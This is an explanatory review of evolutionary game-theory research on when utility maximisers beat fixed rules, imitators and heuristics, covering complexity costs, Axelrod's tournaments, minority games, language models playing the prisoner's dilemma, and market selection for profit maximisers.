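In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, Anthony DiGiovanni, Nicolas Macé and Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, let utility maximisers compete with agents committed to a fixed action. Their main example is the externality game, which has the same form as the market for two related products. Each player chooses a number. If one player chooses $a_i$ and the other $a_j$, the first player's score is

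$\pi_i = a_i(e\,a_j + 1 - a_i)$

where $e$ is positive if the players' actions help each other and negative if they harm each other. Two types of strategy compete:

- A **behavioural strategy** plays one fixed action against every opponent.
- A **rational strategy** adds $\alpha$ times the opponent's score to its own and makes the best reply by that measure. A positive $\alpha$ is altruism, a negative one is spite, and zero is selfishness.

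Each player can see the other's strategy before acting. When only maximisers compete, selection leads to an $\alpha$ of $e/(2-e)$. If $e$ is −0.5, $\alpha$ is −0.2, which is mildly spiteful. The table shows what happens when different agents meet in the game with $e = -0.5$. In its Nash equilibrium, both players choose 0.4.

| Player | Opponent | Player's score | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
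| Selfish maximiser | Selfish maximiser | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| Spiteful maximiser | Selfish maximiser | 0.1607 | 0.1558 |
| Spiteful maximiser | Spiteful maximiser | 0.1563 | 0.1563 |
| Spiteful maximiser | Always plays 0.4 | 0.1596 | 0.1560 |

Spite pays against a selfish maximiser, who gives way. It doesn't pay against an agent that plays 0.4 whatever happens.

If calculating does not reduce an agent's payoff, neither maximisers nor agents with a fixed play can eliminate the other. An agent that always plays 0.417 earns the same as the spiteful maximisers around it. A selfish maximiser in a population that always plays 0.4 also plays 0.4, so it earns the same as the rest. Both populations are neutrally stable, meaning no newcomer can do better than the existing agents, but some can do equally well and remain.

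Any penalty for calculating, however small, breaks these ties. The agent that always plays 0.417 now earns slightly more than the spiteful maximisers and replaces them. Once everyone plays a fixed action, 0.417 is no longer the best choice, because playing 0.396 against it earns 0.1567 instead of 0.1563. The only action that is the best response to itself is 0.4, and a selfish maximiser can't invade a population that plays it, because it would earn 0.16 minus the penalty. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, with such a penalty, always playing the Nash action is the only evolutionarily stable strategy in a broad class of symmetric games between two players. The secret handshake also fails, because recognising fellow members takes still more computation.

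### Paying for every stored response

DiGiovanni and colleagues penalise an agent for each different action it stores. An agent with a fixed action stores only one, so its penalty is small. If the agents also play a second game, equally often, in which $e$ is 0.5 and the Nash action is 0.667, an agent with fixed actions has to store two. A maximiser incurs the penalty once, for its single value of $\alpha$, plus 0.00001 for being able to calculate.

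Among agents that play the Nash action in each game, a selfish maximiser makes the same choices with one fewer penalty, so it spreads if the penalty is more than 0.00001. But an agent that always plays 0.429 in the harmful game and 0.714 in the helpful one can exploit a population of selfish maximisers. They adjust in its favour, and it earns about 0.0013 more per game than they do. Storing the second action is therefore worthwhile unless the penalty is above about 0.0014. This agrees with the simulations, in which the population swung between these two types at intermediate penalties, and a penalty of 0.0015 was enough for maximisers to win.

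Once only maximisers are left, they respond to one another's preferences again, and selection moves them away from selfishness. A single $\alpha$ has to serve both games, so its value depends on the mixture. To find it, the researchers simulated ten agents for 30 rounds. In each round, an agent occasionally switched to a random strategy and otherwise switched to the best reply to a randomly chosen member of the population. They varied three things:

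- **The strength of the externality.** With $e$ close to zero in one game, they varied it from −0.9 to 0.9 in the other. Stronger harm led to more spite and stronger help to more altruism. When $e$ was between −0.1 and 0.1, the maximisers ended up roughly selfish, and when it was −0.01, the games were so alike that agents with one fixed action for both won.
- **The mixture of games.** When games with $e$ at −0.5 and 0.5 were equally common, the result was mild altruism. A likely reason is that two selfish players earn 0.444 each in the helpful game and only 0.16 in the harmful one, so success in the helpful game counts for more. When one game was very harmful (−0.75) and the other barely helpful (0.05), it took only about 10% of harmful games to produce nearly the full amount of spite.
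- **The penalty.** A penalty high enough to bring back maximisers usually raised the population's average score. When 90% of the games were harmful, however, the maximisers became spiteful and the average stayed close to its lowest level.

In the experiments on strength and mixture, the researchers set the penalty for stored responses at about the lowest level at which maximisers almost always won. The results therefore show which preferences evolve when the penalty is large enough, but not whether it is that large in nature. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty of 0.0015, which is 150 times the penalty for calculating, may look unrealistic. They argue that an agent develops a general decision procedure once, but has to keep learning separate responses and recognising when each applies. With more games, a smaller penalty could also be enough. An agent that needed different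 actions for eleven equally common games would incur ten more penalties than a maximiser, so each penalty could be a tenth as large. The researchers suggest that the same trade-off may shape the preferences of AI systems trained together, because training often penalises complex strategies.

### Learning what others want

Selection can tune a stored response only if the same game recurs. *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Robalino and Robson, 2014) considers players who move in turn and keep meeting new outcomes.

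Suppose the first player chooses left or right, and the second player then picks one of the two outcomes on that side. The outcomes on the left are worth 9 and 1 to the first player, and those on the right are worth 6 and 5. Left is the better choice for the first player only if the second player prefers the 9 outcome to the 1 outcome. Each player knows their own payoffs but not the other's.

Robalino and Robson's naive players treat every game as a separate problem. They may be arbitrarily clever in a game they have met before, but in a new one they can use only their own payoffs. A naive player might average those payoffs and choose right, which averages 5.5, over the alternative, which averages 5. If the second player's tastes are unrelated to the first's, any rule based only on the player's own payoffs will be wrong about half the time in games of this kind.

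Sophisticated players watch and remember what others choose. If the second player once chose a fish over a loaf, the first player can use this in every later game that offers the same pair. Robalino and Robson use vervet monkeys to illustrate the difference between knowing what others prefer and repeating what worked before. The monkeys sometimes give the alarm call for a leopard when their group is losing a fight, which makes everyone scatter. A monkey might do this because it understands that the others fear leopards, or because it once gave the call by accident in a losing fight and the result was good.

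Sophisticated players learn faster because there are far fewer pairs of outcomes than games. With 100 outcomes, there are 4,950 pairs but 100 million ways to fill the four places in the example. Suppose that when there are $n$ outcomes, the players play $n^g$ games before the next new outcome arrives, so new outcomes arrive more slowly when $g$ is higher. If $g$ is 2, the players have played about 340,000 games by the time there are 100 outcomes. That is nearly 70 games per pair, but at most 0.3% of the possible games.

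The main theorem concerns games with $A$ actions at each decision. If

$1 < g < A^2 - 1$

then, as outcomes accumulate, one type takes over in every role except that of the last player, who doesn't need to predict anyone. This type learns the preferences of those who move later and chooses its best action in the light of them. The range for $g$ is 1 to 3 with two actions and 1 to 8 with three. Below it, new outcomes arrive too fast even for sophisticated players, and the winner depends on what each type does when it is ignorant. Above it, at least some of the naive players have already met nearly every game they face, so they may do just as well.

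The theorem still holds if sophisticated players incur a small fixed cost in every game. Their mistakes become vanishingly rare, while naive players keep making them in a steady share of games, so a small enough cost can't cancel the sophisticated players' advantage. Outside the theorem's range, the same cost could give naive players the advantage. Robalino and Robson add that memory costs might favour sophisticated players, because a naive player has to remember whole games and a sophisticated one only pairs.

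The result holds in the long run, but it doesn't specify how long that is. The proof allows sophisticated players to choose as badly as possible until they have learned what they need, because such cases eventually become rare. A population that faced novelty for only a few generations might never reach the stage where they are rare.

### Tit-for-tat when the game keeps changing

Robalino and Robson's sophisticated players have to learn how others rank each new outcome before they can use that knowledge. Qi and Vul (2020) criticise this in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, because people can respond sensibly to a completely new game. Qi and Vul simulated agents that try to infer one general fact about an opponent, the weight $\alpha$ it gives to other players' payoffs.

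The simplest agent in the tournament plays tit-for-tat, a rule for the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last action. A goal-based agent uses the payoffs to maximise its own utility, assuming the opponent is equally likely to take either action. An agent with theory of mind assumes that its opponent is one of these goal-based agents and uses Bayes' rule to estimate the opponent's $\alpha$ from its choices. Both kinds of maximiser came in selfish, altruistic and spiteful versions, with an $\alpha$ of 0, 1 and −1 respectively.

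Every pair of agents played 100 rounds, and the payoffs changed each time. Qi and Vul then used the average scores to simulate selection, starting from equal numbers of all seven types.

| Games | What selection produced |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemmas with varying payoffs | Tit-for-tat |
| Symmetric games with two actions | About 70% selfish goal-based agents, 30% selfish agents with theory of mind |
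| All games with two actions | Selfish agents with theory of mind |

Tit-for-tat depends on each action meaning the same thing from one game to the next. In a prisoner's dilemma, copying the opponent returns cooperation for cooperation, even if the payoffs vary. When the next game may be of any kind, an action that helped both players in the last game can harm them both in this one. Across all games with two actions, tit-for-tat did no better than choosing at random.

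A better model of the opponent did not always help. The agents with theory of mind misjudged tit-for-tat and one another because they assumed every opponent was a simple goal-based agent. In symmetric games, these mistakes were serious enough that most of the final population had no theory of mind.

Qi and Vul tested only one heuristic, and it ignores the payoffs. They expect other specialised strategies to fail in the same way outside the games that suit them. This is plausible for rules defined by the names of the actions, but a heuristic could instead use payoffs as cues, for example by choosing the action with the highest possible payoff. The tournament doesn't show how well such a rule would perform.

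### Expected payoff, worst cases and regret

Even an agent that looks at the payoffs must deal with uncertainty about the other player. *Smart Representations* (Galeazzi and Franke, 2017) compares several ways of doing so across 100,000 randomly generated games, using agents that differ in what they believe and what they value.

An agent with a precise belief considers all of the opponent's actions equally likely. An agent with an imprecise belief refuses to rule out any probabilities, and so judges each of its actions by the worst case. Some agents value the payoff itself. Others value the avoidance of regret, which is the difference between what they got and the most they could have got against the same action by the opponent. These combinations produce three criteria:

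| | Precise belief | Imprecise belief |
|---|---|---|
| Values payoff | Highest expected payoff | Maximin (the best worst case) |
| Values low regret | Highest expected payoff | Smallest possible regret |

An agent with a precise belief makes the same choice whether it values payoff or regret. For each action the opponent might take, regret subtracts the same amount from the payoffs of all the agent's options, so their ranking on average doesn't change.

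The difference can be large when a player's belief is imprecise. Suppose two players each get 1 if both go to the café, 2 if both go to the park, and nothing if they miss each other. The worst case is zero in both places, so a maximin player tosses a coin. A player who wants to limit regret chooses the park, because going to the café could mean missing out on 2, and going to the park only 1. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to go to either place also chooses the park, where the expected payoff is 1, compared with 0.5 at the café.

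The next table gives average scores in games where payoffs range from 0 to 10 and the opponent maximises expected payoff using the precise belief.

| Criterion | Games with two actions | Games with two to ten actions | Decisions without an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected payoff | 6.66 | 6.93 | 6.66 |
| Smallest possible regret | 6.66 | 6.56 | 6.32 |
| Maximin | 6.49 | 6.48 | 6.24 |

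In symmetric games with two actions, limiting regret always leads to the same choice as assuming equal probabilities. Galeazzi and Franke proved that in such games, with randomly drawn payoffs, agents who value low regret drive out agents who value payoff if both have imprecise beliefs. Here too, an agent can get a higher payoff by valuing something other than payoff, even though other agents don't respond to what it values.

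This result depends on the agents' beliefs. Agents that value the payoff are at no disadvantage if they can assume equal probabilities, and with more than two actions they beat agents that limit regret. For example, an action that pays 8, 8 or 0, depending on the opponent, has a higher average payoff than one that always pays 5. But it could cause a regret of 5, compared with at most 3 for the safe action, so an agent that limits regret chooses the safe action. In the decisions without an opponent, the researchers drew the true state of the world with equal probabilities, so the agents that assumed equal probabilities were correct.

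Galeazzi and Franke argue that selection can still favour agents who value low regret if the situation determines the belief and agents have an imprecise belief only 2% of the time. These agents do better than agents who value the payoff in that 2% of cases and equally well in the other 98%. But the advantage is small. In a population of agents who value low regret, they average 6.926, while an agent who values the payoff averages 6.924. The advantage could disappear if working out regrets took even a little extra effort.

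Minimising regret is also hard to reconcile with a fixed objective. Suppose the opponent has two actions, against which option A yields 4 and 4 and option B yields 7 and 2. The largest regret is 3 for A and 2 for B, so the agent chooses B. Now add option C, which yields 0 and 8. The largest regrets become 4 for A, 6 for B and 7 for C, so the agent switches to A, although it still rejects C. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains that no single ranking of the options can represent choices like these. The agent still calculates and compares, but which option it considers best depends on the other options available.

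Franke and Galeazzi, in *On the Evolution of Choice Principles*, added a penalty that rose with each further step of thinking about the opponent's reasoning. Populations that reasoned only a few steps ahead could be stable, and regret minimisers could again outperform utility maximisers.

### Why the models disagree

In a single externality game, even the smallest penalty for calculating eliminates maximisers, while Robalino and Robson's sophisticated players can bear a small penalty and still win. The results differ because an agent that always plays 0.4 already has the right answer to the only game it will face, so calculating offers no advantage over it, whereas a naive player keeps meeting games for which it has no answer. In the version with two games, both answers are available again, and the maximiser can win only because storing them carries a heavy penalty.

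The models also favour different objectives. Altruism and spite evolve in the externality games because opponents see them and adjust. Robalino and Robson match players at random from large populations, so no individual can influence what others expect, and selection favours those who pursue their true payoff. Players in Galeazzi and Franke's games cannot see each other's preferences either. In the two-action games, when all agents had precise beliefs, selfish agents averaged 6.66 against a selfish opponent, compared with 6.33 for altruists and 6.32 for competitive agents. Qi and Vul's agents can infer one another's preferences, yet the selfish ones still won. But the tournament only allowed an $\alpha$ of −1, 0 or 1, and the distortions that are advantageous in the externality games are usually much smaller.

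None of these studies includes the alternative Vromen had in mind, an agent with many specialised mechanisms. Naive players can't carry anything over between games, and tit-for-tat carries over the wrong thing. The nearest equivalent, the agent that uses one fixed action for two similar games, beat the maximisers.

All four models also assume that maximisers know exactly what each outcome is worth to them, even in a game they have never played, which gives them a considerable advantage. An animal that meets an unfamiliar food has to guess its value. Such guesses expose a maximiser to the optimiser's curse in each new game, and a rule such as "eat what the others are eating" might serve the animal better.

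## Contests between rules and optimisers

An agent that copies whoever did best last time doesn't need to know what any outcome is worth. In some games, even a far-sighted opponent that knows exactly what the copier will do can hardly get ahead of it. But an agent can keep level with its opponent and still earn a low total, so the winner of a contest between rules and optimisers can depend on whether agents are ranked by their lead over opponents or by their total payoff.

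### Earning more than an opponent

An agent's absolute payoff is what it earns, and its relative payoff is what it earns minus what its opponent earns. In the two-firm market, both firms sell at the same price and production costs nothing, so the firm that produces more earns more whenever the price is above zero. If one firm always produces 0.8, an optimising rival's best reply is to produce 0.1, which leaves a price of 0.1. The fixed-rule firm then earns 0.08 and the optimiser earns 0.01. The fixed-rule firm has the higher relative payoff, but both firms have lower absolute payoffs than the 0.111 each would have earned if both had produced 1/3.

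Relative payoff matters most when an agent's opponent is also its only competitor, as when the richer of two firms will buy the poorer. In a large population whose members meet in pairs, each opponent is only a small part of the competition, so an agent gains almost nothing by lowering one opponent's payoff, and absolute payoff determines which type spreads.

Schipper (2005), in *Imitators and Optimizers in Cournot Oligopoly*, analysed a market with two kinds of firm. Imitators copy the output of whichever firm earned the most in the previous round, while optimisers make the best reply to what the others produced in that round. Every firm occasionally picks an output at random by mistake. Schipper proved that imitators earn more than optimisers in the long run, even though they need to see only each firm's output and profit, whereas optimisers must know their own costs and how the price responds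 to output.

For example, suppose an imitator in the two-firm market starts with an output of 1/4, half the monopoly output, and faces an optimiser that responds to the imitator's last output.

| Round | Imitator's output | Optimiser's output | Imitator's profit | Optimiser's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.094 | 0.141 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| 3 onwards | 0.375 | 0.313 | 0.117 | 0.098 |

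The optimiser does well in the first round, but the imitator then copies its larger output. When the optimiser cuts back in the third round, the imitator is earning more and has no reason to follow. The optimiser loses because it plans only one round ahead and treats the imitator's output as fixed. If it had produced 1/4 throughout, both firms would have earned 0.125 in every round. A more patient optimiser would have earned more, but only as much as the imitator.

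### Imitate if better

In one two-player version of this rule, a player copies the opponent's last action if the opponent earned more, and otherwise repeats their own. In *Once Beaten, Never Again*, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2012) asked how far any opponent could get ahead of a player who follows this rule. They allowed the opponent to be infinitely patient, to make no mistakes, and to know both the rule and the imitator's first action. They call imitation "essentially unbeatable" if the opponent's total lead never exceeds the largest lead possible in a single round, however many rounds are played.

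In the two-firm market, if the opponent produces $x$ and the imitator produces $y$, the opponent's lead in that round is

$(1-x-y)\,x - (1-x-y)\,y = x(1-x) - y(1-y)$

The opponent gets ahead only by choosing an output with a higher value of $x(1-x)$ than the imitator's. The imitator then copies that output, so the opponent can extend its lead only by choosing one with a still higher value. The value peaks at 0.25, at an output of 1/2. An imitator that starts at 1/3 has a value of 0.222, so it can never fall behind by more than 0.028 in total, however many rounds they play.

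Duersch and colleagues proved that, under mild technical conditions, imitation is essentially unbeatable in symmetric two-player games whenever the relative payoff splits into two parts, each depending on only one player's action. The result covers all symmetric games with two actions, as well as many models of price competition, public goods and shared resources.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the rule protects the imitator's relative payoff but greatly reduces its total payoff. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An opponent that defects in the first round leads by 5. The imitator then defects for the rest of the match, because an opponent that returned to cooperation would earn less than the imitator, which therefore wouldn't copy it. If the opponent also keeps defecting,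 it has 204 points after 200 rounds and the imitator has 199. Each would have had 600 if both had cooperated throughout.

An opponent can easily exploit a player who always makes the best reply to the previous round. In the two-firm market, the opponent can produce 1/2 in every round, like the firm that enjoyed selling. It then earns twice as much as the other player, and its lead grows without limit. Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last action whether or not it succeeded, can also fall behind without limit when there are more than two actions. Duersch and colleagues describe a three-action game in which the opponent cycles through the actions and tit-for-tat follows one round behind. Relative to tit-for-tat, the opponent loses 1, gains 10, then loses 1, so its lead grows by 8 every three rounds.

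*Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) describes an earlier experiment in which people competed in a two-firm market against computers programmed with various learning rules. On average, the human players easily beat every program except the one that imitated the more successful player.

### When an opponent can exploit imitation

Imitation fails badly at rock-paper-scissors. If the imitator plays rock, the opponent plays paper and wins. The imitator then copies paper and loses to scissors, copies scissors and loses to rock, and so on. *Unbeatable Imitation* proves that in symmetric two-player games with finitely many actions, an opponent can build an unlimited lead over an imitator only if the relative payoffs contain a cycle of this kind.

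The rule also must not copy the opponent after a tie. Suppose two firms compete on price and the imitator charges exactly what the product costs to make. If its opponent charges more and sells nothing, both earn zero. An imitator that copied the opponent at this point would raise its price. The opponent could then undercut it repeatedly until the price was back at cost, and then repeat the cycle.

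Two opponents acting together can exploit an imitator in a market where one alone cannot. In an example from the same paper, the price is 100 minus total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. In the first round, the imitator produces nothing while two optimisers produce 22.5 each and earn 1,012.5 each. In the second, the imitator copies their output, but one optimiser produces nothing and the other produces 68, which pushes the price just below cost. The idle firm does best, with a profit of zero, so the imitator copies it and produces nothing in the third round. The cycle then repeats, with the other optimiser producing 68. Over four rounds, each optimiser earns 1,991 and the imitator loses 22.5.

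But if all three firms had produced 22.5 in every round, each would have earned 2,025. The optimisers can therefore extend their lead over the imitator without limit and still earn slightly less than they would if all three firms produced 22.5.

The optimiser can also earn more than the imitator in a model by Hehenkamp and Kaarbøe, which Duersch and colleagues mention, where demand changes rapidly. This can happen if the optimiser adjusts as fast as demand does and firms have little reason to cut back when a rival produces more.

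### Tit-for-tat and its opponents

In *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), the political scientist Robert Axelrod reported a computer tournament for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. He wrote that most of the entrants were experts in game theory. The Axelrod library's *Overview of past Tournaments* lists 14 programs plus one that chose at random. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself, and Axelrod ran the tournament five times to reduce the effect of luck. The winner was tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport.

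*Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments* (Tesfatsion, 2003) describes a second tournament with 62 entries and the random program. The entrants knew the full results of the first tournament, but tit-for-tat won again.

Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournament because he ranked programs by their total points across all matches. It can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the opponent has. A program that always defects beats it by 204 to 199. But two tit-for-tat players score 600 each, while two programs that always defect score 200 each.

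Whether this is enough to win a tournament depends on who else enters. The table gives each player's total score from one 200-round match against each of the others, with no match against a copy of itself.

| Players | Each tit-for-tat player | The defector |
|---|---|---|
| Two tit-for-tat, one defector | 799 | 408 |
| The same, plus one unconditional cooperator | 1,399 | 1,408 |
| Four tit-for-tat, one defector, one unconditional cooperator | 2,599 | 1,816 |

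Changing the players or the rules can change the winner without altering how any program plays. Adding one player that always cooperates makes the defector win, because the defector earns 1,000 from that match. Adding two more tit-for-tat players reverses the result. So would having every player in the middle row also play a copy of itself, which would give tit-for-tat 1,999 and the defector 1,608.

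Larger tournaments confirm that tit-for-tat's success depended on its opponents. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, summarises a study of 195 strategies in which those that did well in Axelrod's tournaments often failed against a wider variety of opponents. Successful strategies were still cooperative and reciprocal, but they were also adaptable and slightly envious, although Axelrod had advised players to avoid envy.

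### Rules that a computer has optimised

In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) used computers to design entrants. One design is a table that gives an action for each combination of six moves: the opponent's first two, the opponent's last two and the player's own last two. Each move is either cooperation or defection, so the table has 64 entries and about 18 billion billion possible versions. An evolutionary algorithm searches these versions by testing tables against a collection of opponents, keeping the more successful ones and varying them.

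The researchers then ran a tournament with 176 strategies and matches of 200 rounds, without giving the strategies the match length. They repeated it 50,000 times because 53 of the strategies were partly random. The top 11 strategies had all been through this kind of training. Tit-for-tat won none of the 50,000 tournaments. The table compares points and matches won for some of the entrants.

| Strategy | Average points per round | Average matches won out of 175 |
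|---|---|---|
| Trained table with 64 entries | 2.955 | 48 |
| Trained machine with 16 internal states | 2.952 | 57 |
| Trained rule that remembers one round | 2.901 | 43 |
| DBS, the best strategy without such training | 2.857 | 32 |
| Always defect | below 2.85 | 162 |

The highest-scoring strategies never defect first and quickly retaliate against opponents that do. A strategy that always defects wins over 90% of its matches but doesn't come close to winning the tournament. None of the 15 highest scorers was among the 15 strategies that won the most matches.

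During a match, the trained table is a rule of thumb. DBS is closer to an explicit optimiser, since it analyses its opponent and responds accordingly, but even the trained rule that remembers only one round scored higher. That rule consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round: 100% after both players cooperated, 0% after it defected against a cooperator, 52% after it cooperated and the opponent defected, and 12% after both defected.

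The simple rules that beat calculation during the match came from optimisation before it. The computer tried many candidates, ranked them by a fixed objective and kept the best, much as Russell and Subramanian's designer chooses a program for a machine to run. A person who adopts tit-for-tat because it won Axelrod's tournament also relies on a choice among candidates, though from far fewer of them.

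The training objective affects which strategy training produces. Harper and colleagues also tested two strategies trained to take over a small population instead of to earn the most points. Both learned to recognise their own kind by a handshake and to defect against others. Each won more than 135 matches on average, but neither reached the top 15 by score. In a small population, holding back a competitor can be as useful as earning more, so selection there rewards relative payoff.

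The trained strategies also benefited from training against some of their tournament opponents, an advantage that a newcomer to an unfamiliar field wouldn't have. Repeating the tournament 50,000 times removes nearly all the luck in the players' random moves, but it can't show how the winners would do against new opponents. As with the portfolios chosen by hindsight, the best of many candidates on a known test is likely to do less well on a new one.

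Harper and colleagues repeated the test, but gave every move a 5% chance of being reversed. DBS, designed to cope with such mistakes, came first, followed by two strategies trained with mistakes and then three trained without them. Mistakes especially harm tit-for-tat. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting until another accident interrupts them. In the long run they average 2.25 points a round, compared with 3 without mistakes.

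Optimised strategies can also be more complex than those people design. In *Evolving Strategies for Competitive Multi-Agent Search*, Bahçeci, Katila and Miikkulainen (2023) simulated agents looking for high points in a shared landscape, as firms might look for profitable inventions. Visiting a point can raise the value of nearby points, as when a new market attracts demand, or lower it, as when a market becomes saturated. The researchers evolved a specialised strategy for each set of competitors, and general strategies that did well against many sets. The evolved strategies were more complex than the hand-designed ones and outperformed both them and a method that searches ahead through a tree of possible moves.

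One successful approach was to follow points whose value was rising. This resembles a rule of thumb, but the evolved strategies also switched between several kinds of behaviour at different times. The result therefore supports optimising a strategy in advance, but does not show that the best strategy is simple.

### Rules that work only while others do something else

In 1990, John Rust, John Miller and Richard Palmer ran a tournament at the Santa Fe Institute for programs that trade in a double auction. In a double auction, buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade happens when someone accepts an offer. Thirty programs competed for $10,000, which was divided according to their trading profits. Some used elaborate methods to learn and predict.

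The winning program, by the economist Todd Kaplan, used a simple rule. It waited while the others haggled, then took the deal when the best bid and the best asking price were close together. The other traders had already found a good price, so the program didn't have to estimate one. The rule succeeded in a varied field, but if every trader waits, nobody makes the bids and offers it relies on, and few trades take place.

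Copying has the same weakness, although it can be very effective. In 2010, Luke Rendell and colleagues reported a tournament in which 104 entries competed to survive in a simulated world with 100 possible behaviours whose payoffs changed over time. In each round, an agent could try a new behaviour, observe another agent's, or use one it already knew. Only using a known behaviour earned anything, and agents with higher earnings were more likely to reproduce.

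The winning strategy learned almost entirely by observing others, and gave less weight to older information because payoffs might have changed. Observation worked well because the other agents usually performed the best behaviour they knew. Suppose payoffs are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each agent has tried three behaviours and uses the best. A behaviour copied from a random agent is then worth 0.75 on average, compared with 0.5 for one chosen at random, and the copier doesn't have to test the alternatives itself. If nobody had ever tried anything new, copied behaviours would be no better on average than random ones.

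In some games, a strategy fails completely if everyone uses it. In *Evolution in Minority Games II. Games with Variable Strategy Spaces*, Li, Riolo and Savit studied a game in which an odd number of agents choose between two groups, and only those in the smaller group earn a point. If all the agents reasoned identically and chose the same group, none would ever earn a point. The game simplifies a problem posed by the economist Brian Arthur, in which people want to go to a bar only if it isn't crowded.

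Each agent in the simulations has two tables that use the results of the last $m$ rounds to predict which group will be smaller in the next round. The tables start out random, and the agent follows whichever has predicted better so far. A table with a memory of $m$ rounds has $2^m$ rows, so a memory of three takes 8 rows and a memory of 16 takes 65,536. After every 20,000 rounds, half of the poorest agents receive new random tables, which may have a different length of memory. Li and colleagues ran about 140 simulations with between 101 and 801 agents.

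After the first 20,000 rounds, agents with medium memories had done best. But after many replacements, the richest agents were those with short memories, while those with long memories earned about as much as they would have by choosing at random. With 401 agents, earnings dropped sharply at a memory of about six or seven rounds. Li and colleagues call this being "too clever by half".

Their explanation is that agents do well when they split evenly between the two groups, and that agents with long memories respond to too many different histories to do this. With 101 agents choosing at random, the smaller group contains about 46 or 47 on average. In the best simulations it contained about 49, close to the maximum of 50. The memory length at which earnings drop rises by about one round each time the number of agents doubles, so a larger population can use longer memories.

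The agents with long memories had more information but no better way of using it, since all the tables were random. The result therefore doesn't show that intelligence is a disadvantage in general. In 20,000 rounds, such an agent could use at most a third of the rows in a table with 65,536, so past success was little guide to the rows it would need next. Challet and Zhang had earlier concluded from simulations that more memory is always an advantage. Li and colleagues accept those simulations but think that Challet and Zhang generalised too far from them.

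### Language models in the prisoner's dilemma

Large language models can play these games by reasoning about each move in words instead of following a stored table. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in a series of prisoner's dilemma tournaments against tit-for-tat and other well-known strategies. Players that did well in one stage became more common in the next. The researchers varied the chance that a match would end after each round, partly so that the models couldn't just repeat what they had read about earlier tournaments.

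The models consistently survived and sometimes increased in number. In their written explanations, they considered how long the match might last and what strategy the opponent was using, but they behaved very differently from one another. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors, while Anthropic's was the most willing to return to cooperation after an opponent had exploited it. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even against hostile opponents and did very badly as a result. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these differences may not hold for their successors.

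## Whether markets select for maximisers

Firms and investors that lose money eventually run out of capital, while those that make money can expand. Competition selects among them without the organiser that a tournament needs. Many economists have therefore argued that it leaves only firms that behave as if they were maximising profit, however their managers make decisions.

### The as-if argument

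*The Methodology of Positive Economics* (Friedman, 1953) gives the best-known version of the argument that markets select for maximisers. In Friedman's account, a business whose behaviour happens to match informed profit maximisation prospers and can expand, while any other business loses resources and survives only if outsiders keep adding money. He concluded that economists may assume profit maximisation because it roughly summarises what a firm must do to survive, even if managers act out of habit or by guesswork.

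Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, had made the weaker claim that a firm survives if it makes a profit, even if a larger one was possible, so it only has to do better than its actual competitors. In one of his examples, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and they chose it by luck, though they may look foresighted. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict where the traffic will be without knowing how anyone chose a road.

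Alchian also warned against treating long survival as proof of skill. If a million pairs of people toss coins all day, and each pair stops when the early leader loses the lead, roughly a hundred pairs will still be playing after ten years. If the players leave the game to their heirs, about ten pairs will still be playing after a thousand years. Luck may explain why a firm has lasted a century, depending on how many others started with it.

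According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists admire Alchian's article for reviving their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of maximisation. His argument supports the mainstream reading only if some firm already comes close to the maximum, because selection can work only on what firms try.

### What the argument takes for granted

Friedman's stronger conclusion needs four premises:

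1. **Variation.** Some firms maximise profit, or nearly do.
2. **Persistence.** A firm that behaves profitably now will go on behaving the same way.
3. **Growth.** More profitable firms grow faster.
4. **Time.** Selection has long enough to work before conditions change.

Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, objected that Friedman had not explained why profitable behaviour should persist. If every firm picked a new policy at random each year, last year's most profitable firms would have more money but no better policies. Selection can work only if firms have something like routines, which they keep for reasons other than a fresh calculation of what pays best.

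The growth premise also needs support, because a profitable firm may not expand. Suppose one firm earns 10% a year on its capital and another earns 8%. If both reinvest everything, the first gains on the second by less than 2% a year, and would need about 250 years to go from 1% of their combined capital to half. If the first firm's owners spend half its profit, it grows by only 5% a year and falls behind the second.

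Winter and Richard Nelson later added that the ranking of decision rules by profit may change with market conditions. Selection can itself cause such a change, since successful firms expand and their extra output lowers prices. In the two-firm market, the ranking also depended on how rivals responded to a firm's objective.

In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) tested whether markets select for profit maximisers, using a model where firms can't borrow and grow only by retaining their earnings. Maximisers drive out other firms if they earn consistently higher returns and all the owners are equally patient. Patience is measured by a discount factor, which is lower for owners who care less about the future. When patience differs, the firm with the highest product of return and discount factor survives. For a maximiser that turns 1 into 1.10 each year and whose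 owner has a discount factor of 0.95, the product is 1.045. For a less efficient firm that turns 1 into 1.08 and whose owner has a discount factor of 0.98, it is 1.058, so the less efficient firm drives out the maximiser.

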